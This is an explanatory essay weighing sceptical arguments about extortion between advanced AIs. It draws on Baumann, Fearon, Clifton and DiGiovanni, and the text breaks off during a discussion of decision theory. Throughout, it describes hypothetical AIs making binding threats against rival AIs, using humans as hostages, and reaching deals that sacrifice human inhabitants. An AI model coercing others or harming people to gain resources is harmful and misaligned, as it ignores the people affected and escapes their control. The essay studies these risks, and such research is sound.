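# Would extortion between advanced AIs endanger humans? The sceptical arguments and the replies

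## What extortion between AIs is, and why some think it negligible

Extortion is the use of a threat to obtain resources or concessions, as in ransomware, kidnapping and protection rackets. Some researchers worry that advanced AI systems will extort one another. If several AIs hold real power and want different things, one might threaten to do something its rival hates unless the rival hands over computing hardware, territory or influence. If the rival hates harm to people, the threat might be to harm them, and humans could suffer badly in a dispute in which they had no say.

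Others think the danger is negligible. They expect superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) to settle disputes without carrying out threats, or to refuse to give in to threats so reliably that nobody makes any. Some also doubt that any powerful AI would care enough about humans for another AI to gain by threatening them.

### Threats, trades, warnings and fights

A threat here is an announced plan to harm another party unless it complies, where carrying out the plan would leave the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat. The target is the party whose behaviour the threatener wants to change. A hostage is a being outside the bargain that would be harmed if the threatener carried out the plan. An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out after the target refuses.

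A threat differs from a warning in that carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. A lender who tells a borrower to pay or lose the house is giving a warning, because repossession serves the lender whether or not it was announced beforehand. An AI that says it will seize a rival's data centres is also giving a warning if it would profit from seizing them anyway. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because a threatener has good reason to pretend that it would gain by following through.

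Tobias Baumann, in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, points out that extortion and trade have the same payoff structure, because in both the parties haggle over a price and do worse if they fail to agree. They differ in how that failure compares with what would have happened by default. A seller who walks away leaves the buyer where the buyer started, while an extortionist who carries out a threat leaves the target worse off than if the two had never met. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, sets out conditions for extortion based on this difference. The threatener must prefer the target's surrender to every other outcome, and the target must find surrender worse than the default. Carrying out the threat must be worse than the default for both of them, and worse for the threatener than dropping it. If it didn't have to leave the target worse off than the default,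 the conditions would also fit ordinary negotiation, where each side hints that it will walk away.

Baumann admits that "default" is a vague notion. It could mean what an agent would have done if it were simply pursuing its own goals. On that reading, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency extorts a pure egoist, though hardly anyone would call it extortion. Baumann's practical explanation is that people condemn extortion because most agents lose from living in a world where it works, and tolerate retaliation against harmful acts because most agents gain from living in a world where it happens.

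Extortion also differs from collateral damage, such as a city freezing because two AIs fought over its power grid, in that the extortionist chooses the harm, and chooses it because the target minds. A threat works better the more the target dreads it, so the harm may be far worse than anything a fight would cause by accident. This is much of the reason the Center on Long-Term Risk is concerned. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems* counts several scenarios of deliberately caused suffering among the largest "s-risks" (risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale) in expectation.

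### Alice's button

Baumann's standard example is small enough to work through completely. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and an extra dollar is worth the same to them however many they have. By pressing a button, Alice can wipe out everything Bob owns, though doing so costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Baumann gives the payoffs in a companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*:

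| Outcome | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, or Bob refuses and Alice lets it go | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Both of them prefer payment to the button being pressed. Pressing it destroys $10,500 between them, whereas payment only moves $1,000 from one to the other. The same preference would hold for any payment below $10,000.

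The first reason Bob may still refuse is that Alice would lose money by carrying out her threat, ending up with $9,500 instead of $10,000. Under a standard test in game theory, called subgame perfection, a plan is rational only if each step would still be worth taking when the time came. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in a research agenda on conflict between AIs, applied this test to one-off threats between rational agents and found that nobody ever carries one out. The agenda also lists reasons this result may not hold. An agent that deals with others repeatedly can build a record of carrying out its threats. People also often punish others at their own expense. In experiments where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing, people typically reject unfair offers.

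So Bob has to guess whether Alice will press. Paying costs him $1,000 and refusing risks $10,000, so he should refuse if he thinks the chance that she presses is below 10%. If Alice has bound herself to press after a refusal, she gains $1,000 when Bob pays and loses $500 when he doesn't, so the threat is worth making only if she thinks the chance that he pays is above one in three. Their guesses may not match. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is 50% likely to pay, while Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that she will press. She threatens, he refuses, and she destroys his money, although each of them acted sensibly on what they believed.

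Bob's second reason to refuse is that paying shows other potential extortionists that he pays. If giving in once led to four more demands of the same size, and he met them all, it would cost him $5,000 in total, and he should hold out unless he thought Alice more likely than not to press. Baumann suggests that this may be why so many people feel strongly that one should never give in.

Baumann uses three ratios to judge when extortion is attractive. The first is Alice's possible gain divided by her possible loss, which is 1,000/500, or 2. The second is Bob's loss from paying divided by the additional loss if she pressed the button instead, which is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11. The third is the harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice, which is 10,000/500, or 20. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second below 1 and the third above 1. These are rules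 of thumb that Baumann doesn't derive, but the first two thresholds are easy to interpret. When Alice's possible gain equals her possible loss, she needs Bob to pay at least half the time. When paying costs Bob half of what the button would destroy, he should pay only if he thinks there is at least a 50% chance that she will press it. If the button cost Alice $5,000, she would need him to pay at least five times out of six. If she demanded $9,000, he should refuse unless he was at least 90% sure that she would press it.

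The prospect of retaliation can make extortion much less attractive. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Her button now in effect costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000 (Baumann allows him to go into debt). Her ratio of gain to loss drops from 2 to 0.4, and the ratio of harm to cost from 20 to 4.4. Baumann thinks that retaliation, for instance through the courts, may be one of the main reasons why extortion is fairly rare in human society. AIs that answered to no court would have to deter extortion by threatening retaliation themselves.

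Other factors on Baumann's list depend on the other agents present. Threats work poorly in a population that never gives in and quickly punishes extortionists, or when the harm would hit something that the threatener or its powerful neighbours care about. Several extortionists might threaten one target at once, each outbidding the last. The target could not satisfy them all, so someone would be more likely to follow through. Baumann doubts that such auctions would work well, because every further demand makes refusing everybody more attractive. A target can also prepare by finding allies or by putting its wealth into things that an extortionist can't use, such as a PhD, which can't be handed over. Most agents would benefit if extortion became harder in general, but each can leave the work to the others.

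### What makes a threat believable

Bob's choice depends on whether he believes that Alice would press the button. She can convince him with a credible commitment, which binds her future behaviour in a way he can verify. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* lists four ways to make a threat plausible when carrying it out would harm the threatener. The threatener can bind themselves irrevocably, stake something they would lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational (or be it).

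If Alice rigs the button to go off automatically if Bob refuses, and can prove this to him, he must choose between $9,000 and nothing. But if Bob first proves that he has destroyed his only means of sending money, Alice has no reason to threaten him, since he can't pay. If they both do these things without seeing that the other has, the button goes off because Bob can't pay and Alice can't call off the threat.

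Humans bind themselves with contracts, reputations and sometimes visible anger. AIs might have better tools. A program whose code another program can read could in principle prove what it will do. An AI could also build a successor designed to keep a particular promise, then hand control to it. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, names commitment, self-modification (including the creation of successors) and the ability to model other agents as the features of machine intelligence most likely to change how powerful actors bargain. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), adds that interpretability tools, which let an outsider examine a model's internal workings, could help verify a commitment. AIs could also make conditional commitments, whose content depends on what the other side has committed to. In one of DiGiovanni's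 examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it insists on at least half and fights if they disagree.

It is uncertain how well AIs will be able to verify each other's commitments. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, observes that the idea of AIs reading each other's source code dates from a time when people expected AI to have an elegant, compact design. Systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. They may even be worse at honesty than humans, who share an evolutionary history and adapted to living with one another. An AI could rebuild itself to be readable, but its counterpart still couldn't be sure what it had changed in its surroundings beforehand. Leskelä considers substitutes, such as an arbitrator with far more computing power that several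 AIs build together, or chains of trust in which A believes C because both believe B. Leskelä also describes a path on which early AIs are poor at commitment despite being superhuman at other things, and their successors are much better at it.

A better ability to make commitments would not obviously make humans safer, because it would let AIs make peace agreements that hold but would also make threats more workable. Baumann argues that even two agents that could simulate each other perfectly would have no obvious solution. The threatener might foresee a refusal and make no threat, but at first sight it is just as plausible that the threatener verifiably commits itself to carrying out the threat, and that the target foresees this and gives in.

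### From a threat to harmed humans

For humans to suffer from an executed threat, five things have to happen, and the sceptics' claims apply at different points:

| What has to happen | Sceptical claim that would prevent it |
|---|---|
| Several powerful AIs have conflicting goals | None of the three |
| One of them threatens another | Advanced agents refuse threats, so making them does not pay |
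| The target refuses | Rational agents reach a settlement |
| The threatener carries out the threat | Rational agents reach a settlement |
| The harm falls on humans | Humans matter too little to serve as hostages |

The sceptics grant the first condition. A world in which one actor dominates all the others would not meet it. Clifton accepts that such a world looks safer from conflict at first glance, but doubts that the full analysis is so simple.

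Any one of the three claims would be enough to make the danger negligible if it held without exception. But they fit together less well than the table suggests. The claim that AIs will settle assumes that targets will compromise, while the claim that AIs will refuse threats assumes that they won't. A threatener that has already committed itself will carry out its threat if the target refuses. The claim about hostages also depends on the target, because rivals have a reason to threaten people only if the target AI cares about them.

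Threats can also harm humans when nobody carries them out. Suppose Bob is an AI that manages resources on behalf of people. When he pays Alice the $1,000, nobody suffers and nothing is destroyed, but the people he works for have less, and Alice has learned that threatening him works. The money has been transferred, so how bad the loss is depends on what Alice does with it. An executed threat destroys value, and if the hostages are humans, the destruction may consist of their suffering. People whose first concern is preventing suffering will therefore care mostly about executed threats, while those who want human values to shape as much of the future as possible also have reason to worry about steadily losing resources to threateners.

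The sceptical claims differ in which losses they rule out. If rational AIs always settled, no threats would be carried out, but the payments could go on indefinitely. If nobody made threats because they were never worthwhile, there would be no payments either.

### Who worries, and who does not

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, has done much of the work on the subject. As of late 2026, one of its two main research agendas concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all parties at least as well off as they would have been under the original bargaining, however that would have gone. The Center presents them as an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AIs, especially AIs that can make credible commitments. The effort is small; the Center hoped to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget.

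*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a more mainstream report, also lists coercion and extortion among the forms of conflict that advanced AI might bring. Its 44 authors come from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, though it states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Clifton is among the main contributors. Its examples are modest compared with astronomical suffering. An AI might threaten to reveal private information that it gathered by surveillance, or hack another system to limit its resources. The experiments it cites in discussing conflict deal with the overuse of shared resources and with escalation in simulated wars, so they are at best indirect evidence about extortion.

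The sceptics have mostly made their case in forum posts and comments. A typical comment appeared under *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a question on the forum LessWrong about why so few people prioritise s-risks. The commenter argued that a superintelligence will have strong reasons to be good at bargaining and won't need humans to teach it. The commenter also argued that wars between AIs whose goals have nothing to do with human ones are not a great concern. In other threads, commenters have argued that sufficiently rational agents would agree on who would win a war and divide the stakes accordingly, or that the right response to a threat is to ignore it.

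Arguments in this form tend to lack a model, and their premises can be hard to identify. People who consider a risk negligible have little reason to write a paper about it, so this isn't evidence that the arguments are wrong. The formal work also has gaps. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton note that research on agents transparent enough to make conditional commitments had neglected private information, which is what the other party cannot observe about an agent's strength, potential losses or willingness to fight. For example, Bob doesn't know whether Alice would really press the button.

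## Would rational AIs settle without carrying out threats?

The hopeful view of bargaining between AIs starts from waste. If Alice presses her button, she and Bob lose $10,500 that they could have divided between them, and two agents clever enough to see this coming ought to be able to avoid it. The argument has three premises:

- Carrying out a threat costs both sides something, so some deal exists that both prefer.
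- Rational agents find such a deal and accept it.
- Superintelligences can verify whatever the deal depends on, and can bind themselves to keep it.

If all three are true, no superintelligence will ever carry out a threat against another.

Scholars of war have long faced the same puzzle, because war also destroys what the two sides could have shared. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom quote an older remark by Brito and Intriligator that both sides would usually gain if the likely loser paid the likely winner instead of fighting.

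### The range of deals that beat a fight

The standard model comes from *Rationalist explanations for war* by the political scientist Fearon (1995). Suppose two AIs, A and B, both want a stock of computing hardware worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the fight costs each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. A prefers any peaceful division that gives it more than 50. B prefers any that leaves it more than 30, so A gets less than 70. Both therefore do better with any division that gives A between 50 and 70 than they would by fighting.

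In general, if A wins with probability p and the two sides would lose c_A and c_B by fighting (as fractions of the prize), the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is c_A + c_B, the total loss from the fight, however strong or weak A is. The same holds for Alice and Bob. Once Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses, Bob would pay up to $10,000 to stop her, and she would pay up to $500 to avoid pressing it. That range is $10,500 wide, which equals the total amount the button would destroy.

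Fearon's argument for this needs three assumptions: there is one true probability that A wins, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the prize is divisible. Few disputes fail the last condition, since the parties can add side payments, link one issue to another or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. On the second assumption, Fearon doubts that many leaders have preferred all-or-nothing bets to a safe share, and names Hitler as a possible exception.

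The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B puts its own at 0.65. A wants at least 50 and B now wants at least 55, but there is only 100 to share. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate. On this view, a disagreement like this must come from something that one side knows and the other doesn't. The sceptics are therefore right that sufficiently rational AIs would agree on who would win, if they had shared everything they knew.

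### Empty threats and binding ones

In Fearon's model, the two sides fight if they fail to agree. But with extortion, if Alice is free to choose at the end, the natural result of failing to agree is that nothing happens. Pressing the button after Bob refuses would cost her $500 and gain her nothing, so Bob can safely refuse, and she has no reason to threaten him.

Another pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by deviating alone. This is the usual minimum standard for a stable outcome. Alice plans to press if Bob refuses, and Bob plans to pay. Given her plan, he does best to pay, and because he pays, she never has to press. But this equilibrium relies on Alice planning to do something she would no longer want to do if Bob refused, and subgame perfection rules out such plans.

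Commitment changes who ends up with Bob's money by removing her last choice. Once Bob can see that the button is rigged, he pays, even if she demands nearly all of his $10,000. The button still goes unpressed, so the sceptics are right that nobody carries out a threat in a one-off game without secrets, whether or not commitment is possible.

Clifton warns in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that small improvements in the ability to make commitments could increase the losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment would remove them ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). In the example of the $1,000 demand, suppose Alice can bind herself to carry out her threat but can't fully prove it, so only 30% of people in Bob's position would pay. Threatening them would lose her $50 on average, so she doesn't. If better technology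 makes her more convincing and 60% would pay, a threat earns her $400 on average. She now makes it, and the 40% who refuse lose everything. If she became perfectly convincing, everyone would pay, and the share of encounters ending in an executed threat would fall back to zero.

### What conditional commitments can do when nobody has secrets

The best mathematical support for the sceptics comes from work on conditional commitments. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) illustrate the idea with a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive. Each does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither were, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each spouse can hire either a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates if the other side has also hired a flexible lawyer and is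 aggressive otherwise. Hiring a flexible lawyer is safe, because that lawyer will be aggressive against a tough one. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they get the cooperative outcome even though neither trusts the other.

Conditions like these can be impossible to satisfy together. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment (here, the text of its advertisement) instead of the resulting action (its price).

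Their theorem covers every two-player game with finitely many options. It provides a set of commitment devices, which the players are free not to use. With these devices, any feasible outcome can arise in equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure when the other does its worst. The outcomes include lotteries. In one of the paper's games, two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2, and if only one fights, that one gets 10 and the other gets nothing. No single pair of actions gives both players more than 2, but if they decide who gives way by a coin toss that neither can rig, each gets 5 on average.

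So if AIs can make conditional commitments and have no secrets from each other, a peaceful settlement is always available, which is much of what the sceptics need. But the theorem also allows extortion to succeed. Alice can destroy everything Bob has, so his floor is zero, while hers is $10,000 because he can't take anything from her. The theorem allows outcomes in which she never threatens him, outcomes in which he hands her $9,999, and some wasteful outcomes. It doesn't determine which one occurs, and agents that hold out for different equilibria can end up with incompatible demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) notes that research in this tradition has concentrated on the equilibria themselves, not on agents that fail to coordinate on the same one. Kalai and colleagues also describe their devices as mathematical constructs that may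 have no natural counterpart in real life.

### A threatener that has to guess

Everything so far assumed that each side knew what the other would accept. Now suppose that a threatener doesn't know how much its target wants to avoid the harm. With probability 0.7 the target would hand over up to 100 to prevent it, and otherwise it would hand over at most 40. The threatener can make only one demand and is committed to carrying out the threat if the target refuses, in which case the threatener would lose 10.

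| Demand | Chance that the target pays | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 100 | 70% | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 67 |

A rational threatener demands 100 and accepts a 30% chance of having to carry out the threat. It would make the same choice as long as it thought the target at least 46% likely to pay, so that risk could be as high as 54%. Increasing the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat does little to discourage the larger demand. If the target is 70% likely to pay, that loss would have to rise from 10 to 100 before the modest demand became equally attractive.

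Neither side in this example made a mistake. In the unlucky case, the target would have paid 39 and the threatener would have accepted it, and both would have preferred that deal, but the threatener couldn't tell that it was in that case. Fearon proves a general version of this. When one state can seize territory but doesn't know the other's cost of fighting, seizing more raises the risk of war but gives a better result if the other state gives in. As long as the first state's own costs aren't too large, its best choice usually carries some risk of war.

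A threatener that can bind itself has a reason to rule out lowering its demand to 40 after a refusal. If the target expected the lower demand, it would refuse the first one even when it would have paid 100, and the threatener could never collect more than 40. The ability to make commitments therefore works against a settlement here.

Asking the target what it would pay doesn't help either, because a target that would pay 100 will say it would pay only 40. Fearon shows that such statements don't change the risk of war if a state loses nothing by making them, at least when the demanding state doesn't choose its demands at random. In the 1914 crisis, for example, Russian officials told Germany more than once that Russia would not stand by while Austria crushed Serbia. The warnings had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to say this whether or not it was true. The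 German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

A party can make its claims more believable by doing something that it would avoid if they were false. States do this when they mobilise troops or publicly stake their reputations. But the most informative signals tend to create a real danger of fighting, since only a state ready to fight would risk sending them. Refusing a demand can also be a signal. Fearon mentions small nations, such as Finland and the Chechens, that fight a losing war against a large one to show others that they are hard to subdue. An AI that expected many extortionists might refuse the first for the same reason, and let it carry out its threat.

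### Why the target may not prove what it would pay

A superintelligent target might be able to open itself to inspection and prove that it would pay no more than 40. Economists have a result about such situations, called unravelling, which they trace to work by Grossman and by Milgrom in 1981. Suppose targets have limits of 40, 70 or 100, and the threatener always leaves a small saving to a target that proves its limit. Targets with a limit of 40 prove it, because they would otherwise face a demand they would have to refuse. The threatener can then infer that any silent target would pay at least 70, which gives targets with a limit of 70 a reason to prove theirs too. Only targets with a limit of 100 stay silent. The threatener therefore knows every target's limit, demands slightly less than that from each, and never has to carry out a threat.

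This supports the second premise, because the possibility of proof can be enough to reveal the truth. But unravelling needs conditions that may not hold. One is that everybody knows the target could prove its case. In the earlier example with two kinds of target, suppose half of those that would pay only 40 cannot prove it. Out of 100 targets, 15 show their proof and pay 40. The other 85 are silent, and 70 of them would pay 100. The threatener demands 100 from all 85 and carries out its threat against the 15 that won't pay it, so proof only halves the number of executed threats, from 30 to 15.

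Clifton gives reasons why even very capable AIs might lack such proof. How willing a complex civilisation of AIs is to fight could depend on so many things that an outsider could learn this only by running computationally demanding simulations of what it would do. Showing code may not be enough either. Leskelä worries about opacity, and *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an owner can change its code after the inspection.

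A target may also be able to prove its case but lose something by doing so. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) describes a case in which two countries dispute a territory. Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 100 and war does 10 worth of damage to each country. Country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, but Country 1 doesn't know which it is. Country 1 makes a single offer. A weak Country 2 would accept 20, while a strong one would accept no less than 50. If Country 1 offers 50, it keeps 50 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when Country 2 is weak and gets a war worth 40 − 10 = 30 when Country 2 is strong. The low offer is better on average if Country 1 thinks the chance of a strong army is below 60%, but a strong Country 2 will respond to that offer by going to war.

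A strong Country 2 could prove its strength by inviting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which Country 1 would attack. Once convinced, Country 1 would offer only 50, which is what a strong Country 2 expects from war anyway. Since inspection would gain it nothing and lead to a sneak attack, Country 2 keeps quiet and fights. If it could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, unravelling would work again. An AI whose strategy, secrets and vulnerabilities are entangled in one neural network might be unable to reveal one without the others.

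On Fearon's account, Japan was in a similar position before its 1904 war with Russia. Russian leaders believed that they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it struck at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and a good plan for exploiting them. It would have accepted a compromise, but it couldn't convince Russia of its strength without giving the plan away.

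Fearon's two examples, the wars of 1904 and 1914, were not cases of extortion. They make it plausible that real governments fall into this trap, but two cases chosen to illustrate a mechanism can't show how often threats between states fail. Critics could also blame the wars on human error that a superintelligence would avoid.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

The sceptics' best reply is that AIs could reveal their private information conditionally. Conditional commitments without such disclosure are not enough. Forges showed in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) that when agents have private information, these commitments can achieve only "incentive compatible" outcomes, in which no agent could gain by pretending to be a different kind of agent. That excludes many good settlements. For example, a settlement that gives strong countries 60 and weak ones 30 fails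 because every weak country will claim to be strong. In some classic bargaining problems, no incentive-compatible outcome avoids waste in every case.

DiGiovanni and Clifton let the commitment devices control disclosure as well as action. Each agent's device examines the other's to check that it is the one they are both supposed to use. If so, it reveals its owner's secrets and carries out the agreed settlement. If not, it reveals nothing to the other agent and punishes it, so an agent that tries to cheat faces a punisher whose secrets it doesn't know. With such devices, every feasible outcome that gives each agent at least its floor can arise in equilibrium, including all the outcomes without waste. In the territorial dispute, Country 2 reveals everything only if Country 1 has bound itself to leave the weak point alone and to hand over a share that matches Country 2's real chance of winning.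 A strong Country 2 then gets 60 and Country 1 keeps 40, each 10 more than it would expect from war.

The same paper describes how computer programs could do this. Each program simulates the other to see whether it will disclose and cooperate, then does the same. These simulations could go on forever, so each program has a small probability of cooperating without checking, which leaves it slightly open to exploitation. An AI that shows its code also risks revealing its secrets before any deal is made. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the AIs put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents.

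Clifton draws the natural conclusion that agents who can disclose conditionally and keep commitments always have a peaceful equilibrium available, so if they don't disclose conditionally, it must be because they can't. Much of the dispute over private information then becomes a technical question about what AIs will be able to build. A sceptic who expects superintelligences to have tools like the secure box has a good answer to the example of the threatener that has to guess.

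Nobody has built such tools for agents like these. DiGiovanni and Clifton write that neither human institutions nor current AI systems are transparent enough for the scheme, which they present as an ideal standard. They worry that AIs whose developers didn't coordinate may be unable to understand each other's commitments, which may be encoded in neural network parameters. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the same doubt, because conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code.

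More transparency could also make threats more tempting. In the guessing example, the threatener earned 67 on average. If every target could prove its limit, the threatener would collect 100 from seven targets in ten and 40 from the rest, or about 82 on average, and would never have to carry out a threat. If setting up a binding threat cost 70, the threatener would leave alone targets whose limits it couldn't see, because threatening them would lose money. It would still threaten targets that could prove their limits, for an average profit of about 12, so only those targets would end up paying. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises a related finding by Kovarik and colleagues about agents that can simulate one another. Simulation can bring about cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave agents worse off by making new threats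 possible.

### Other ways for rational agents to fail

Clifton tries to list every reason why agents that maximise expected utility might end up with an outcome they all like less than some alternative. Private information is one of these reasons, and Clifton argues informally that the list is complete apart from a few implausible edge cases.

| Cause | How it leads to conflict | What would help |
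|---|---|---|
| Private information that agents can't or won't disclose | One side gambles on what the other will accept | Verifiable disclosure, with conditions if necessary |
| No way to commit to peace | One side would later gain by breaking the deal | Binding commitments |
| A prize that can't be divided, and no lottery | No compromise lies between the two demands | Side payments or a fair way to draw lots |
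| Agents settle into a bad equilibrium | Each expects the worse pattern of behaviour from the other | Communication before they act |
| Miscoordination | Each aims at a peaceful deal, but at a different one | Rules agreed beforehand for resolving clashes |
| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | An agent adopts a hostile policy as the safer choice | Better knowledge of the other's policy |

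Clifton thinks agents are unlikely to coordinate on a bad equilibrium when a better one is available, and calls it implausible that they would fear punishment for cooperating. AIs should also find it easy to draw lots for something they can't divide. The remaining reasons rational AIs might carry out threats are private information, miscoordination and the inability to commit to peace.

The inability to commit matters most when the balance of power is shifting, as Fearon shows with a model of preventive war. Suppose the disputed hardware yields 1 unit of value in each period, and both AIs discount the future so that owning it forever is worth 10. B would win a fight today with probability 0.7, but A is growing, and from the next period on B's chance will be only 0.4. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. If B attacks now, it can expect 7 − 1 = 6. If it waits, A will take 70% of the hardware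 in every later period, the most it can take without provoking a fight. Even if A let B have everything today, B would get only 3.7 in total, so B attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave B 65% forever, since B would get 6.5 and A would get 3.5, while A can expect only 2 if B attacks. But A can't convince B that it will honour the deal once it is stronger. AI systems whose abilities grow in sudden jumps would be very vulnerable to this problem.

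B profits from its attack and never needed to announce it, so the attack isn't an executed threat. But extortion involves the same kind of commitment problem. If Alice can't bind herself to leave Bob alone after one payment, he may refuse a demand he could easily afford because he worries that more will follow.

Superintelligences could commit to a treaty by building a joint successor whose goal is to carry it out, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". Fearon points out that a rising power can also remove the reason to attack it by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. AIs might do this more easily than states, for instance by handing over hardware. The inability to commit looks like the easiest of the three remaining problems for advanced AIs to solve, though Clifton doubts that they will have the tools early enough. An AI that took the time to design a more transparent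 successor might fall behind its rivals.

Better tools for commitment and disclosure don't remove miscoordination, however, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what the others have done.

### Agents that don't mind a fight

The first premise, that carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off, depends on what the agents want. Clifton describes two kinds of agent for which it may be false. A purely spiteful agent wants only to make another agent worse off. An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its own preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents with different preferred settlements would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to commit.

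Clifton considers these extremes quite unlikely. Milder versions could still matter, because they shrink the range of deals that both sides would accept. Suppose Alice puts some value on Bob's losses. If each dollar he loses is worth five cents to her, his $10,000 loss offsets the $500 she loses by pressing the button. Above five cents, she would press it even without making a demand, so her announcement would be a warning instead of a threat. If she values his losses as highly as her own gains, pressing is worth $9,500 to her and each dollar Bob pays is worth two. She will then accept no less than $4,750, whereas without spite she would in principle accept any payment. Deals are still possible, but the range has shrunk by about half, so a misjudgement by either side is more likely to lead to a proposal outside it. If Alice cares only about Bob's losses, there is no deal that both prefer.

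An AI might acquire spiteful preferences by accident. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by giving up some of its own score to lower everyone else's. Evolutionary theorists have proposed similar pressures to explain spite in nature. An AI that learns its values from human behaviour might also pick up vindictiveness that people would disown on reflection. Clifton offers both ideas as hypotheses. More intelligence would not correct these preferences, because a spiteful agent can be perfectly rational.

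### Losses that the bargainers don't count

Extortion could still succeed even if the sceptics are right on every point so far and AIs always reach what economists call efficient outcomes, where no alternative would be better for all of them. When Bob pays $9,999, nothing is wasted and no other outcome would be better for both him and Alice, so the result is as efficient as if she had never threatened him. In Fearon's model, too, a state that can make a single demand and knows its rival's limits takes everything up to the point where the rival would rather fight.

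The efficiency of a deal also depends only on the preferences of the parties to it. Two AIs might settle a quarrel by dividing a region and clearing it of its inhabitants, and the deal can be efficient if neither AI cares about them. Hostages' preferences don't count either. A target that would give up only 40 to stop a threat from being carried out might be an AI that cares a little about the people the threatener would harm. Those people have no say in the decision and would give everything they had to escape, but refusing a demand for 100 still makes sense by the target's own values.

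Fearon deliberately leaves out the human version of this problem, in which leaders benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer from it, but considers it very important in practice. Clifton likewise distinguishes conflict that harms the AIs from conflict that harms humans. Even if rational AIs avoid the first kind, this protects humans only to the extent that the bargaining AIs care what happens to humans.

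## Would advanced AIs refuse threats, so that none are made?

A settlement saves Bob from the button, but he still has to pay. Other sceptics expect him to keep his money as well. Alice's threat is worth making only if she thinks the chance that he pays is above one in three, so she leaves him alone if she is certain he won't. On this view, capable AIs will notice that refusers get left alone and will become refusers themselves, and once they all have, nobody has a reason to make threats.

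The argument's weak point is what Bob does if Alice threatens him anyway. He can see that the button is rigged, so refusing would now be much worse for him than giving in. If he would give in at that point, and Alice can predict it, his earlier resolve won't deter her. So the argument works only if a rational agent has a reason to refuse even then, and threateners know that it will.

### Why refuse when paying is cheaper?

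The usual test case is a game in which one player, the Proposer, suggests how to split $10. The other, the Responder, can only accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. *Ultimatum Game*, a page on the reference site Arbital, compares how agents should play under different theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic view, an agent should pick the action with the best effects. Since $1 is better than nothing, the Responder accepts $1, and a Proposer who knows this offers $1.

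Logical decision theory is a family of rival theories associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent of this type treats its choice as the output of a line of reasoning that others may already have worked through. If the Proposer predicted the Responder's answers before making an offer, those answers helped to determine the offer. An updateless agent, which follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation, still counts this effect after the $1 has been offered. Suppose Bob reasons this way before any threat is made. If Alice can predict him, a policy of paying leaves him with $9,000 and a policy of refusing leaves him with $10,000. He therefore chooses to refuse, and he sticks to that policy if a threat arrives.

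Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since Bob seems to be giving up $9,000 to influence a prediction that Alice has already made. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed a paper on functional decision theory, one of this family of theories, for a philosophy journal that later rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why the theory has gained little acceptance in academic philosophy and why it seems wrong to him.

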